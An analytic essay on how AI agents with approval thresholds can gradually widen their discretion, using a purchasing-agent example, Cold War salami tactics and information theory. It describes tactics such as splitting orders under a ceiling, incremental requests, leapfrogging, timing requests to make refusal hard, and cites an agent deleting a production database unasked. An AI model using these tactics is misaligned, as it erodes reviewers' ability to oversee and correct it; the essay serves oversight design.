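# Boundary-probing proposals and the gradual erosion of limits on AI discretion

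## AI proposers, human reviewers and limits on discretion

A boundary-probing proposal is a request for approval that lies close to the limit of what the reviewer will accept. Employees, suppliers and regulated firms all make such requests. They have mattered more in practice since companies began giving AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, the power to spend money, agree contracts and change computer systems. Most companies let an agent do small or routine things without asking and require a person to approve or veto the rest. One worry is that each approval near the limit makes a slightly bolder request easier to approve, until the agent has more discretion than anyone would have granted at once. A more favourable view is that an organization learns where its limits are by considering such requests.

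Long before AI agents existed, finance departments gave each role a spending ceiling and sent anything larger up the hierarchy. Rijo (2026), in *Approval threshold*, divides every such ceiling into a measure (usually the value of one transaction), a limit, and an escalation path that specifies who receives the request and what happens if nobody answers. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI applied nearly the same arrangement to AI agents. They wanted a person to authorize decisions such as a large, irreversible payment, and wondered how to keep the reviewer from becoming a "rubber stamp".

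Companies now make serious use of AI agents in purchasing. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate supplier deals with binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, an agent from the software company Coupa assembled 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks of use, but a person or a separate system had to release the money. Some companies are stricter, such as the advertising firm Fluency, which gives language models no power to spend. Rijo remarks that this amounts to a threshold of zero.

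### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company has an AI agent buy parts and services. The agent may spend up to $10,000 on an order without approval, but it must submit larger orders, and unusual orders at any price, to a finance manager. The agent is the *proposer*, the party that puts forward actions or rule changes for approval. The manager is the *reviewer*, the party that approves or refuses them. A committee or a second AI system could also be the reviewer.

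*Discretion* is the range of actions the proposer may take without asking, which here means ordinary orders up to $10,000. A *limit* is a boundary that the organization has set or intends, and this company has two. The first is the limit on the agent's discretion, which the policy states as a number. The second is the limit on which orders the manager should approve among those that reach her. They should meet a real need, come from a sound supplier and have a sensible price, but companies tend to write these criteria down only in part. The *edge* is the point at which reviewers' actual behaviour changes from approving to refusing.

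An order for $10,001 is past the limit on discretion and probably nowhere near the edge, since the manager will wave it through. Say that in January she refuses orders above about $30,000 when the supplier is new to the company, and that by September she is approving them up to $45,000. Nobody has touched the policy, and the agent still cannot spend $10,001 unasked. The edge has moved by half all the same. If no one decided that it should, the movement is *drift*. (Drift can also run the other way: a manager with a bad supplier fresh in her mind may tighten.)

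When approval is almost certain, the requirement to ask is more a delay than a check, and the agent can in effect count on $45,000. Its discretion has not strictly grown, because it still has to ask.

### Three kinds of approval

When the manager says yes, she may be approving one action, granting a standing permission or changing the rule.

Approval of one action covers only that action. Rijo gives an example from the Ad Context Protocol, an open standard for software agents that buy advertising. An agent authorized to spend up to $20,000 per transaction proposes a $25,000 television buy. A separate governance program holds the order, and a person approves it on the condition that delivery reports come weekly instead of at the end. The system logs the approval, the approver and the condition. The agent's limit stays at $20,000, so the next $25,000 buy has to go through the same review.

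A *standing permission* covers the proposed action and future actions of the same kind. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can stop before it runs a command, such as the one that starts a project's tests, and show the user a menu. "Yes" runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves a rule in a settings file, and the agent may then run matching commands in every later session on that project. Anthropic offers the lasting option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. This precaution makes sense because it is easy to write a rule that allows too much. Placing a wildcard one word earlier turns permission for a single function of the version-control tool git into permission for all of them.

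When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks for approval, it may also draft a standing rule for the user to accept. The *Rules* page of OpenAI's documentation advises users to check the draft carefully before accepting it. The agent is therefore proposing to widen its own discretion when the user mostly wants to get on with the job. Users can also grant overly broad permissions without the agent's help. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". Python is a general programming language, so that permission covers almost anything a program can do.

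The purchasing equivalent would be a manager granting "always allow orders from this supplier" on the basis of one $12,000 order. Unless the manager sets a spending limit, this permission also covers a $200,000 order. It may also stay in force after the reason for it has gone. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026), Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, says that people usually open up permissions to solve one specific problem and then forget to close them. Shavit and colleagues had earlier suggested having agents stop at intervals until a person reauthorizes them, which would largely solve this problem.

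A rule change alters the written limit itself. In October 2025 the US government raised its micro-purchase threshold, below which an official may buy without competing quotes, from $10,000 to $15,000. The Federal Register notice, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), is an example of an open change. The agencies had published a draft in November 2024, and thirty-three respondents commented on it. The agencies estimated that about 49,000 more awards would fall under the threshold, adding about 9 percent to the roughly 562,000 already there. They raised the threshold to offset inflation. A dollar limit can therefore rise without giving officials more latitude in real terms, and inflation shrinks a limit that is left unchanged for ten years.

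Private rules can create some of the same friction. Rijo reports that under the Ad Context Protocol, anyone who wants to switch off mandatory human review must supply a written reason, an approver's email address and an approval no more than a day old. The reason can be as short as twenty characters, so it may explain little, but the file still records who approved the change.

Standing permissions and rule changes therefore widen discretion openly. They add a line to a settings file or policy, which someone who objects can find and remove. Approving a single action leaves the written limits unchanged and can widen discretion only through precedent. The $25,000 television buy is now logged as approved. When the agent proposes another, the reviewer can look up the last one, and now has to explain what is different this time in order to refuse. The condition about weekly reports may or may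 not carry over to the new purchase. The precedent can matter even if nobody invokes it in bad faith. An AI proposer is also unusually well placed to use precedent, since software can search every past verdict for the most favourable comparison, while a human buyer would remember only a handful.

Approving individual requests easily leads to approving them in advance. A manager who has approved the same supplier ten times has good reason to choose "always allow" the eleventh time. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, endorse letting organizations relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that the agent earns its autonomy. Much then depends on what counts as demonstrating reliability.

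### "No more than $10,000" and "nothing unusual"

The two halves of the purchasing agent's limit go wrong in different ways.

Anyone can check a numerical limit, and software can enforce it. The company's payment system can block an $11,000 order that lacks an approval, whatever the agent has concluded about the order's merits. Similarly, in Anthropic's Claude Code, the program around the model enforces the permission rules, and instructions to the model do not change what the program allows. A ceiling of this kind changes only when someone edits it. Its weakness is in what it measures. If the $10,000 limit applies to each order, the agent can split a $24,000 purchase into three orders of $8,000, and the manager sees none of them. The company could close that gap by capping the cumulative total instead, but no single figure captures everything it cares about. For example, a $6,000 prepayment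 to a firm with no street address is well under the ceiling.

The word "unusual" serves that purpose, and official guidance relies on similar words. Singapore's framework for AI agents, which Bengio and colleagues summarize, calls for human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, boundaries that the user has defined, and "outlier behaviour". But whether something is an outlier depends on what it is compared with. For the purchasing agent, the obvious comparison is with the company's past purchases, and every new purchase adds to them. After ten prepayments to new suppliers, another one is no longer unusual. A reviewer can therefore apply the rule faithfully throughout and end up allowing what she would once have stopped.

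Defining "unusual" precisely does not remove the problem. Suppose an order counts as unusual if it exceeds the largest earlier order from the same supplier by more than 20 percent. Starting from $2,000, the agent can place orders for $2,400, then $2,880, and so on. The eighth increase brings the order to about $8,600, and none of these orders has gone to the manager. A single jump from $2,000 to $8,600 would have gone to her. The ninth increase would bring the order to about $10,300, which is over the numerical ceiling. Up to that point everyone has followed the rule and its wording has not changed, but the largest order that counts as ordinary has more than quadrupled.

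### Why refusals become rare

The agent can also learn from the manager's verdicts on the orders it submits. The company may train the agent on these verdicts or store them in a memory that the agent consults. In Claude Code, a user who refuses an action can attach a comment, which the program passes to the model as the reason for the refusal. A veto takes time and leaves the job undone, so an agent that aims to complete purchases will come to favour orders that pass. It can do this without scheming, as a good junior buyer does, and it is mostly what the company wants.

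However, once the agent learns to avoid refusals, the record no longer shows where the manager's cutoff is. Suppose she approves orders from new suppliers up to $30,000, as she did in January, and the agent submits a hundred such orders in the first quarter, spread evenly from $10,000 to $60,000. She approves about forty and refuses about sixty, so anyone who reads the file can place the cutoff to within several hundred dollars. By the second quarter the agent has learned to submit nothing above $28,000, and she approves all hundred orders. Her cutoff then moves to $45,000, and in the third quarter she again approves all hundred.

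If the edge were perfectly sharp, that third-quarter record would have a probability of 1 whether the edge was at $30,000, $45,000 or $1 million, so the record gives no reason to prefer any of these. Real reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so a stray refusal at $27,000 would provide a little information about where the edge is.

When a reviewer becomes stricter, the file shows it. If the limit had fallen to $20,000, refusals would have appeared at once among the orders between $20,000 and $28,000. But when a reviewer becomes more lenient, the file shows no evidence until the agent submits an order between the old limit and the new one, which it has learned not to do.

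A low refusal rate can mean that the agent knows the limit of what the manager will approve and stays within it, that the limit has loosened, that the manager has stopped reading the requests, or only that most of them were harmless. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, an AI reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests, and nobody could tell from that ratio alone where the reviewer's limit was. This matters when an agent is supposed to earn autonomy, because a clean run of approvals is the natural basis for a standing permission but partly reflects how well the agent predicts the manager.

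The company can recover some of the missing information by placing an order near where it believes the edge to be, say at $35,000. An order placed to learn from the manager's decision is a *probe*. If she refuses, the edge is below $35,000. If she approves, the edge is above it, but the file now also holds an approved order for that amount, the agent has learned that the amount passes, and the manager has agreed to something she would have refused in January. An agent with bad aims could send the same order. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that treats the user as "approver" in one of its five levels, lists among its open questions how to detect a misaligned agent that gradually talks inattentive users into risky approvals. Even with an honest agent, the manager's approval could mean either that her edge was already above $35,000 or that the order moved it there.

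## What a proposal near the limit can teach

The $35,000 order is worth sending because nobody knows beforehand what the manager will do with it. If the agent sends her a routine $12,000 order instead, she approves it and the company knows what it knew the day before. Information theory puts a number on the difference. If the chance of a refusal is p, her verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

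bits, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. At even odds a verdict carries exactly one bit. When the chance of refusal is one in ten it carries 0.47 bits, and at one in a hundred only 0.08. So an agent that has learned to avoid refusals mostly sends orders whose verdicts are nearly empty.

Many permission decisions are fairly predictable. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share in various situations, and built a model to predict their answers. The model was right 85.1 percent of the time, and 94.4 percent when it made only the predictions it was confident in. Someone with the model would learn at most about 0.6 bits on average from a person's actual answer, and about 0.3 bits in the confident cases. These were hypothetical questions about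 data sharing, though, and a finance manager's decisions may be harder to predict.

A verdict can also carry a full bit of information and be worth nothing. If the company has decided to stop using new suppliers, it no longer matters whether the manager would have approved $35,000 for one. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general condition that an answer has no positive information value if it changes no belief, no authorization and no estimate of what later actions are worth. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this logic to an assistant that asks the user a question only if the expected benefit of the answer, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the benefit of acting at once. The penalty depends on message length, starting at 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user and increasing from there. For a probe, the penalty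 would also have to include the effect of an approval on the manager's later verdicts, which is much harder to estimate than a word count.

### Results that only approved orders have

A verdict shows the company where the limit is. To judge whether the limit is in the right place, the company also needs to know how orders turn out, and it never sees the outcome of an order the manager refuses. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have a visible outcome. The standard example is bail, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). A court finds out whether a defendant would have come back for the hearing only if the judge let the defendant go. The same problem in medicine is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. Doctors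 tend to give the definitive test to patients who already look ill, so a study of those patients can misjudge how well a cheaper test works on everyone else.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls running into the problem while consulting for a microlender that wanted to compare an AI system with its human loan officers. The comparison was easy for loans the officers had made but the system would have refused, because the company knew whether the borrower had repaid. But when the officers had refused a loan the system would have made, the company had no repayment data.

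The same goes for the purchasing company. Suppose it considers a looser rule that would have approved 15 of the last 100 orders that the manager refused. Those 15 might all have gone well or all gone badly, so the rule's failure rate is uncertain by 15 percentage points, and rereading the file will not reduce that uncertainty. A limit that is too loose eventually leads to lost deposits and missing parts, which people notice, but one that is too strict can stay that way for years because it has no visible effects.

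This seems to me the best argument for probing, and lenders have a careful way to do it. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows that a lender who starts from biased data and lends only above its current threshold can end up with a threshold that is too high. To correct this, the lender also lends to a few applicants who fall just short. One setting controls how often it does this, and another fixes a floor below which it never lends, since mistakes cost more the further an applicant is from the threshold. The lender can also offer a very small loan first. That is cheaper, but the result is noisier and the correction slower, because someone may repay $200 on time and still default on $20,000. A $4,000 trial order from a new supplier would involve the same tradeoff.

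### Halving and creeping

The number of probes an agent needs to find an edge depends heavily on where it places them. Suppose for simplicity that every order from a new supplier goes to the manager, and that the agent knows only that she would approve a very small order and refuse one for $100,000. It wants to locate the edge of what she will approve to within $1,000, or one unit on a scale of 0 to 100.

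The fast method is to propose the midpoint of whatever range is left. If the edge is at $30,000, the agent first proposes $50,000 and the manager refuses. It proposes $25,000 and she approves. She refuses $37,000 and $31,000, then approves $28,000, $29,000 and $30,000. After seven proposals and three refusals, the agent has narrowed the edge to between $30,000 and $31,000. Seven proposals are enough wherever the edge is, because each one halves the range. About half of them are refused, because the edge is roughly as likely to be below the midpoint as above it.

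The slow method is to propose $1,000, then $2,000, and so on. The agent gets thirty approvals and then, at $31,000, its only refusal. If the limit were near the top of the scale, the agent would need up to a hundred proposals, and the average over all positions is about fifty. Both methods yield the same 6.6 bits, the information needed to identify one position in a hundred. The slow method gains this information a little at a time, starting with a proposal that has a 1 percent chance of refusal.

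The study of learners that choose their own questions is called *active learning*, and this saving is its standard example. According to *Activized Learning* (2011), if a learner that takes examples as they come needs m answers to locate a threshold, one that picks its examples needs only log₂(m) + 1, or about eleven verdicts instead of a thousand.

All of this assumes that the edge stays fixed. If every approval instead raises it by $1,000, the creeping agent never meets a refusal, and its search continues for as long as the manager keeps raising the edge. By the time an order for $30,000 has been approved, the edge is at $60,000. If each approval raises the edge by only $500, the search does end, but the last order to pass is for $59,000, nearly twice the original edge.

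Halving does far less harm on the same assumption. If each approval moves the edge by $1,000, the search ends after seven proposals, four of them approved, and the edge moves from $30,000 to $34,000. Refusals help here because they give the agent information and, on this assumption, don't move the edge.

### Why an honest agent may creep

Honest agents, not only manipulative ones, may have reason to creep toward the limit, because halving is risky. The halving agent's first order was for $50,000, which is $20,000 more than the manager wants to approve. If she approves it by mistake, the company has bought $50,000 worth of parts from a firm it knows nothing about.

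Such mistakes are not rare. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually approved 96 of the 238 excessive actions they saw, or 40 percent. If the manager erred that often, she would approve at least one of three orders beyond her edge almost 80 percent of the time.

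Engineers who tune machines have a similar problem, because a bad setting can wreck the machine. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, describe a learner that starts from one setting known to be safe. It tries only settings that it currently estimates to be safe with high probability, and uses each result to work out which others are safe too. An earlier algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt, explores near the boundary of the settings it classifies as safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which applied a version of SafeOpt to small four-rotor aircraft, explains that this is efficient because the settings with the most uncertain estimates are usually on that boundary.

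A purchasing agent built this way would ask for $12,000, then $14,000, then $17,000. It would be behaving responsibly, but its requests would look much like those of an agent trying to wear the manager down.

The analogy with aircraft is imperfect in ways that matter. A test flight returns a measurement, so the learner can watch performance fall off and stop in time. A bare yes or no gives no such warning, although a manager who adds "this is about as high as I'd go" supplies one. And the point at which an aircraft becomes unstable does not shift because someone tested a setting next to it. The safety guarantees in this literature are for a fixed constraint, so a cautious learner can stay inside the safe region at every step only if the region's boundary does not move in response. With a human reviewer that is exactly what is in doubt. (A company can also put some of its questions hypothetically,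 so that a mistaken yes buys nothing.)

### When the edge is a band

Real managers don't always decide the same way, so suppose this one approves nine in ten orders at $26,000, half at $30,000 and one in ten at $34,000. Her limit is then a range about $8,000 wide, and anyone looking for a single figure can only look for the middle, $30,000, where she refuses half the orders.

*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) compares this kind of search to finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. The closer the tested dose is to the answer, the less each result helps. No practical number of orders will distinguish $30,000 from $30,100, so the paper's method accepts any point where the approval rate is close enough to the target.

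Noise makes the search longer, and the cost climbs steeply. If every verdict has the same chance e of being wrong, the number of proposals needed to search n positions is roughly log₂(n) / (1 − H(e)). For a hundred positions, that comes to about 13 proposals when one verdict in ten is wrong and about 229 when four in ten are. (The formula leaves out smaller terms, so the true numbers are somewhat higher.)

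The usual remedy for noisy answers is to repeat the question. The procedure in *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) divides the remaining range into quarters and repeats the question at the three dividing points until the answer at one of them is statistically clear. This works if each answer is independent of the earlier ones, but a manager who has seen four versions of the same $30,000 order remembers them and may approve the fifth to be rid of it. Noise therefore gives even an honest agent a reason to make many proposals near the limit, where an extra approval seems most likely to move it.

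Reviewers can also err mostly in one direction. Yan's participants approved many excessive actions, but they also approved most of the actions they had asked for. A refusal from such a reviewer is good evidence that a proposal went too far, while an approval is only weak evidence that it did not. Even if reviewers approve every legitimate action, an approval multiplies the odds of legitimacy by only 2.5 when they also approve 40 percent of excessive ones. If the odds were even beforehand, the approved action still has a 29 percent chance of being out of bounds.

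### What the two sides get out of it

A hard case gives the manager practice that six months of easy orders do not. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests testing reviewers with proposals that contain a material error, and blocking the proposed action before it can have any consequence. Hard cases also test the rule. If the manager refuses $37,000 for a new supplier but approves the same amount for another whose work a colleague vouches for, she has been using an unwritten criterion, which the company can now write down.

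The proposer learns where the limit is and may also gain discretion. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a programming agent that adjusts how often it checks in according to the developer's past verdicts. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make it less likely to ask about that file in later sessions, and three denials on a more sensitive file make it more likely to ask about that one. An approval therefore both informs the agent and gives it partial permission to act without asking. An agent that wants more discretion can benefit from submitting a proposal that is certain to pass, even though it learns nothing from the verdict.

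Knowing the limit also helps a self-interested proposer in a more ordinary way. An agent that knows the manager will approve anything up to $30,000 has no reason to look for a supplier who would do the job for $22,000, unless saving money is one of its aims.

Refusals can be just as useful to the agent. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) studies a proposer who can keep making offers until the reviewer accepts one. The reviewer has an ideal amount, which the proposer does not know, and she dislikes departures from it in either direction. Suppose the agent has no monthly budget and wants $100,000. A frugal manager would ideally grant $45,000 but would accept up to $90,000 rather than leave the agent with no budget. A generous manager would ideally grant $80,000.

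Asking for $100,000 and coming down after each refusal gets the agent about $90,000 from either manager. A generous manager who is in no hurry will expect the lower requests and wait for $90,000, which is closer to what she wants.

The agent can do better by first asking for slightly less than $60,000, which the frugal manager accepts and the generous one refuses. The generous manager refuses because this is more than $20,000 below her ideal, while $100,000 is only $20,000 above it. Her refusal shows that she is generous, since a frugal manager would have accepted, so the agent now asks for $100,000 and has no reason to come down. Ali and colleagues call this tactic *leapfrogging*. With these figures, it beats a steady $90,000 if the agent thinks there is more than a three-in-four chance that the manager is generous.

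The tactic depends on a reviewer who wants much of what the agent is offering, so it suits a budget better than a dubious order she would rather never see. She can also refuse an offer she finds acceptable in the hope of a better one, and then her refusals no longer show where her limit is. The model has more than one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by abandoning. In some equilibria the proposer leapfrogs. In others it starts with a large request and quickly reduces it, and a patient reviewer gets close to her ideal unless that ideal is extreme. Ali and colleagues treat the choice between equilibria as a matter of norms, which suggests that a company may be able to influence it, for instance by expecting an agent to justify any request larger than the one the reviewer has just refused.

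Their game ends with the first acceptance. They mention, but do not work out, a version in which an accepted offer becomes the starting point for the next round of bargaining. That version comes closest to the purchasing agent's position.

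## The difference between probing a limit and widening it

The $35,000 order may reveal the limit of what the manager will approve or move that limit, and a single order can do both whatever the agent intends. Intent is therefore a poor guide to approvals, though people usually rely on it to decide whether someone is testing a limit or pushing it.

A *probe* is a proposal close enough to the edge that the verdict is in real doubt, and whose value lies at least partly in what the verdict reveals. A *widening step* is a proposal whose approval enlarges what the proposer will be able to do next. Either the proposer no longer has to ask about certain actions, or the reviewer becomes more likely to approve some later request than she would have been had she never seen this one. The comparison matters because an approval may only bring to light a tolerance that was there already. (A company with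 many managers could check by sending the $35,000 order to half of them, and a $37,000 order to all of them a month later.)

The agent's purpose appears in neither definition, and a proposal can fit both, one or neither.

| | Approval leaves later verdicts alone | Approval widens what can follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict in doubt** | A hypothetical question about a $35,000 order | A real $35,000 order that the next request can cite |
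| **Verdict predictable** | A routine $12,000 order | A routine $12,000 order with "always allow this supplier" attached |

The hypothetical question belongs on the left only if the manager does not feel bound by her answer.

Widening steps can cause *drift*, which is movement of a limit that no one specifically decided on. Drift can also come from a change of manager or a busy quarter in which the manager reads less carefully. Some widening steps cause no drift because someone decided to give the agent more discretion, as when the finance director raises its ceiling from $10,000 to $15,000 after consulting the auditors.

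### Intentions, labels and permissions

The Berlin crisis of 1958 shows that the right response to a probe may depend little on the intent behind it. On November 10 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said in a speech that the time had come for East Germany to control access to West Berlin, where the United States, Britain and France kept troops. In *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, George and Smoke (1974) think he probably planned the remark but allow that he may have got carried away. They argue that a prompt American reply made sense either way, because it could stop a blunder from becoming a demand or answer a deliberate test.

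For two weeks the US government did not officially reply, partly because President Eisenhower did not want to seem "edgy". On November 14 Soviet personnel held three US Army trucks outside Berlin for eight and a half hours, and Eisenhower suspended convoys while he consulted his allies. On November 27 the Soviet government sent a formal note with a six-month deadline. George and Smoke admit that nobody can know whether a firm early answer would have changed the outcome, but they think silence was more likely than a reply to encourage the Soviet side. Leaving a request unanswered in the manager's queue can have a similar effect, particularly if the software treats a week's silence as consent.

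An AI agent may not intend either to probe a limit or to widen it. If it has learned from past verdicts which orders pass, it may send larger ones simply because they have started to pass.

Calling the proposal a test does not prove that it is one either. Writing "test order, not a precedent" is easy, so an agent that wanted more latitude would write it too. The label helps if the company acts on it, for example by keeping the order out of the file that the manager and the agent search for comparable orders.

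A better criterion is what approval would let the agent do, since anyone can read that from the proposal's wording. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests authorizing in stages. A person first authorizes limited exploration, the agent uses what it finds to look for a plan within its existing permissions, and it requests any expansion separately. The purchasing agent might be allowed to collect quotes for up to $50,000 but have to ask again before placing an order. This prevents approval to explore from also serving as approval to expand the agent's permissions, but it does not deal with the precedent an approval can set.

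### The twin agents

Suppose the company runs two purchasing agents that differ only in their goals. One is trying to find the manager's limit so that it can stop sending her orders she will refuse. The other is trying to spend more with less supervision. Both send her the same $35,000 order, with the same supplier and justification.

The manager cannot tell the two agents apart, however carefully she reads. If she thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance she was dealing with the ambitious agent, she should still think so afterwards, because evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses favours neither. If approving the ambitious agent's proposal moves her edge by $1,000, approving the curious agent's does too. So an honest probe can widen the limit, and an auditor who establishes that an agent has no bad motives has not shown that the edge is where it was.

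The manager can learn more from a run of proposals. Suppose that after an approval, the curious agent asks for more one time in five and otherwise goes back to ordinary buying, while the ambitious agent asks for more four times in five. Each further request then quadruples the odds that the agent is ambitious. Two such requests raise her suspicion from 10 percent to 31 percent and then to 64 percent.

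Those figures make the manager's task look easier than it is, because a curious agent that is still searching also asks for more after a yes. The difference should show once the search is over. An agent that finds the limit to within $1,000 by repeatedly halving the range needs seven proposals, and then has little reason to ask again until something changes. If it keeps proposing slightly more than the last approved amount, curiosity becomes a weak explanation. Even so, an honest agent that starts with orders it knows are safe and raises the amount cautiously could look much the same for months.

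How an agent responds to a refusal is another clue. A curious agent whose $37,000 order is refused has learned what it wanted to know, and its next proposal is likely to be lower. An ambitious one might resubmit the order with a more persuasive justification, split it in two, or wait until the manager is on holiday. The clue is not conclusive, because an honest agent with an erratic manager also has reason to ask twice, and an ambitious agent that takes small enough steps is rarely refused.

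### Probes and pressure between states

Scholars of the Cold War drew a similar distinction. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, summarizes George and Smoke's account of how a state gets past an opponent's threats. In a *limited probe*, the challenger starts a small, reversible crisis to make the defender clarify an ambiguous commitment. In *controlled pressure*, the challenger knows that the commitment is firm and tries to wear it down by exploiting local advantages and persuading the defender that its options are few and risky. The Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 is the standard case of controlled pressure. Levy's examples of a limited probe include the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961. The Wall stood for twenty-eight years, so "reversible" must mean that the builders could have stopped if they had met resistance. Because they met too little, the result of the probe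 became the new status quo.

The purchasing agent could probe a limit or try to widen it. The instruction to buy "nothing unusual" is ambiguous, and submitting an order for refurbished parts would prompt the manager to explain what she means by it. Since "no more than $10,000 without approval" is already clear, an agent that wanted to wear that limit down would have to make refusal awkward, perhaps by submitting large orders an hour before the production line runs out of parts. The company can check, without knowing the agent's motives, whether the limit was unclear and whether the timing of the request made it unusually hard to refuse.

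According to Levy, deterrence failed gradually in nearly all of George and Smoke's eleven cases. Gradual failure gives the defender more warning, but it also gives the challenger feedback it can use to refine its tactics. But George and Smoke chose cases in which deterrence had failed, so we can't tell from them how often small steps work.

The best-known name for advancing in small steps is *salami tactics*. "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of a 1966 book by the economist Thomas Schelling, illustrates it with a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, which puts no more of the child in the water than before. The child then wades at the same depth, which seems no different, and goes a little deeper, arguing that the depth averages out. Soon the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight. The tactic works because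 "in", like "unusual", has no sharp boundary at which to object. Schelling adds that salami tactics can fail, as they eventually did for the Soviet Union in Cuba. The 1958 deadline over Berlin also passed without any major Soviet gain.

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) defines the term more strictly as the repeated use of limited *faits accomplis* to gain influence at a rival's expense without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli changes the situation without the other side's consent, so that side must either accept the change or take on the burden of undoing it. In *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, Jackson (2016) borrows the political scientist Oran Young's description of it as "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate".

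A proposal takes effect only if the other party acts on it. If the manager does nothing, no order goes out, unless the company treats silence as consent. But AI agents sometimes act without asking first. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. An agent that splits a $24,000 purchase into three orders of $8,000 is doing a milder version of the same thing. When an approval requirement works, the agent has to request such actions instead of simply taking them.

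This puts a reviewer in a better position than a state facing a fait accompli. Maass cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War, states have gained territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as by threats. But consenting makes it harder to object later. A government that loses territory without agreeing to it can keep protesting, while the manager has to argue against her own decision when the next order cites the one she approved.

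Maass uses a formal model to identify five conditions that make salami tactics attractive, and tests them on the American annexation of Florida. President Madison sent agents to stir up rebellion there. He annexed the district around Baton Rouge in 1810 and the one around Mobile in 1813. General Andrew Jackson seized nearly all the remaining Spanish forts in 1818, and the next year Spain agreed to give up the territory. Most of the conditions also apply to purchasing.

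| Condition | Florida | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance is costly | War threatened the rest of Spain's empire | A refusal delays a part and may start an argument |
| Reversal is unlikely | Spain had too few troops to restore its authority | The company may never recover a prepayment |
| Each step is cheap | A few agents and local rebels did much of the work | Software can write a request in seconds |
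| The other side does not fear more steps | US leaders blamed private adventurers and pleaded self-defence | Each order comes with its own good reason |
| Further gains are possible | East Florida, and later Texas, lay beyond | A higher edge allows larger orders |

The possibility of further gains is the only condition that gives the ambitious agent a motive the curious one lacks. The other conditions come from how the company makes and reviews purchases, and they make the curious agent's orders easy to approve too.

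In Maass's model, the defender gives way when it expects resistance to do more harm than good, now and later. Suppose a refusal costs the company $500 in delay and argument, while the latest increase in order size adds $100 of expected loss. A manager who considers only this order should approve it, but she should refuse if she expects approval to lead to more than $400 of further losses. If refusing the first of thirty such increases would have prevented the rest, a manager who approves them all accepts $3,000 of expected loss to save $500. She can make this calculation only if she sees the series, and an agent that plans only one order at a time cannot warn her of it.

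### The argument for erosion

The case for thinking that small approvals will wear away a limit rests on four premises.

1. The reviewer approves some proposals at the edge.
2. Each approval moves the edge outward.
3. The proposer aims its next proposal at the new edge.
4. Nothing moves the edge back.

Prepayments to new suppliers all go to the manager as unusual orders. Suppose her edge for them starts at $10,000. The agent asks for $10,800, which is 8 percent more, and she approves. That becomes her new edge, and the agent again asks for 8 percent more. After n approvals the edge is $10,000 × 1.08ⁿ, or about $21,600 after ten and $100,600 after thirty. At one prepayment a week, thirty approvals take seven months. She would have refused a request for $100,600 in the first week.

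Reviewers surely approve some proposals at the edge, since the edge is where they approve some and refuse others. The argument also holds if the manager isn't lax. If she refused half the prepayments and her refusals had no lasting effect, the agent would still reach $100,600, but after about sixty proposals instead of thirty.

Whether approvals move the edge is a matter for experiments on judgement, but the size of the movement matters as much as its direction. If each approval moved her edge by 4 percent instead of 8, thirty would take it to about $32,400. If each movement were half the one before, so that the edge rose by 8 percent, then 4, then 2, it would never get past about $11,700 however many orders she approved. The argument therefore needs approvals to go on moving the edge by a similar proportion, which is a good deal more than saying that they move it. (Small steps may also succeed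 against someone whose judgement never shifts. In a bargaining model by James Fearon, which Good Authority's *'Salami tactics' in the East China Sea* (2013) summarizes, states can concede small enough demands without going to war.)

Whether the next proposal aims for the most the manager will now approve depends on the agent and the business. If the parts the company needs cost $12,000, an agent that buys only what the company needs will stop there, even if the manager would approve more. But an agent can aim for the new maximum without caring about latitude. If larger prepayments earn bigger discounts and the company rewards the agent for discounts, the agent will tend to request the larger prepayments that the manager has recently begun to approve.

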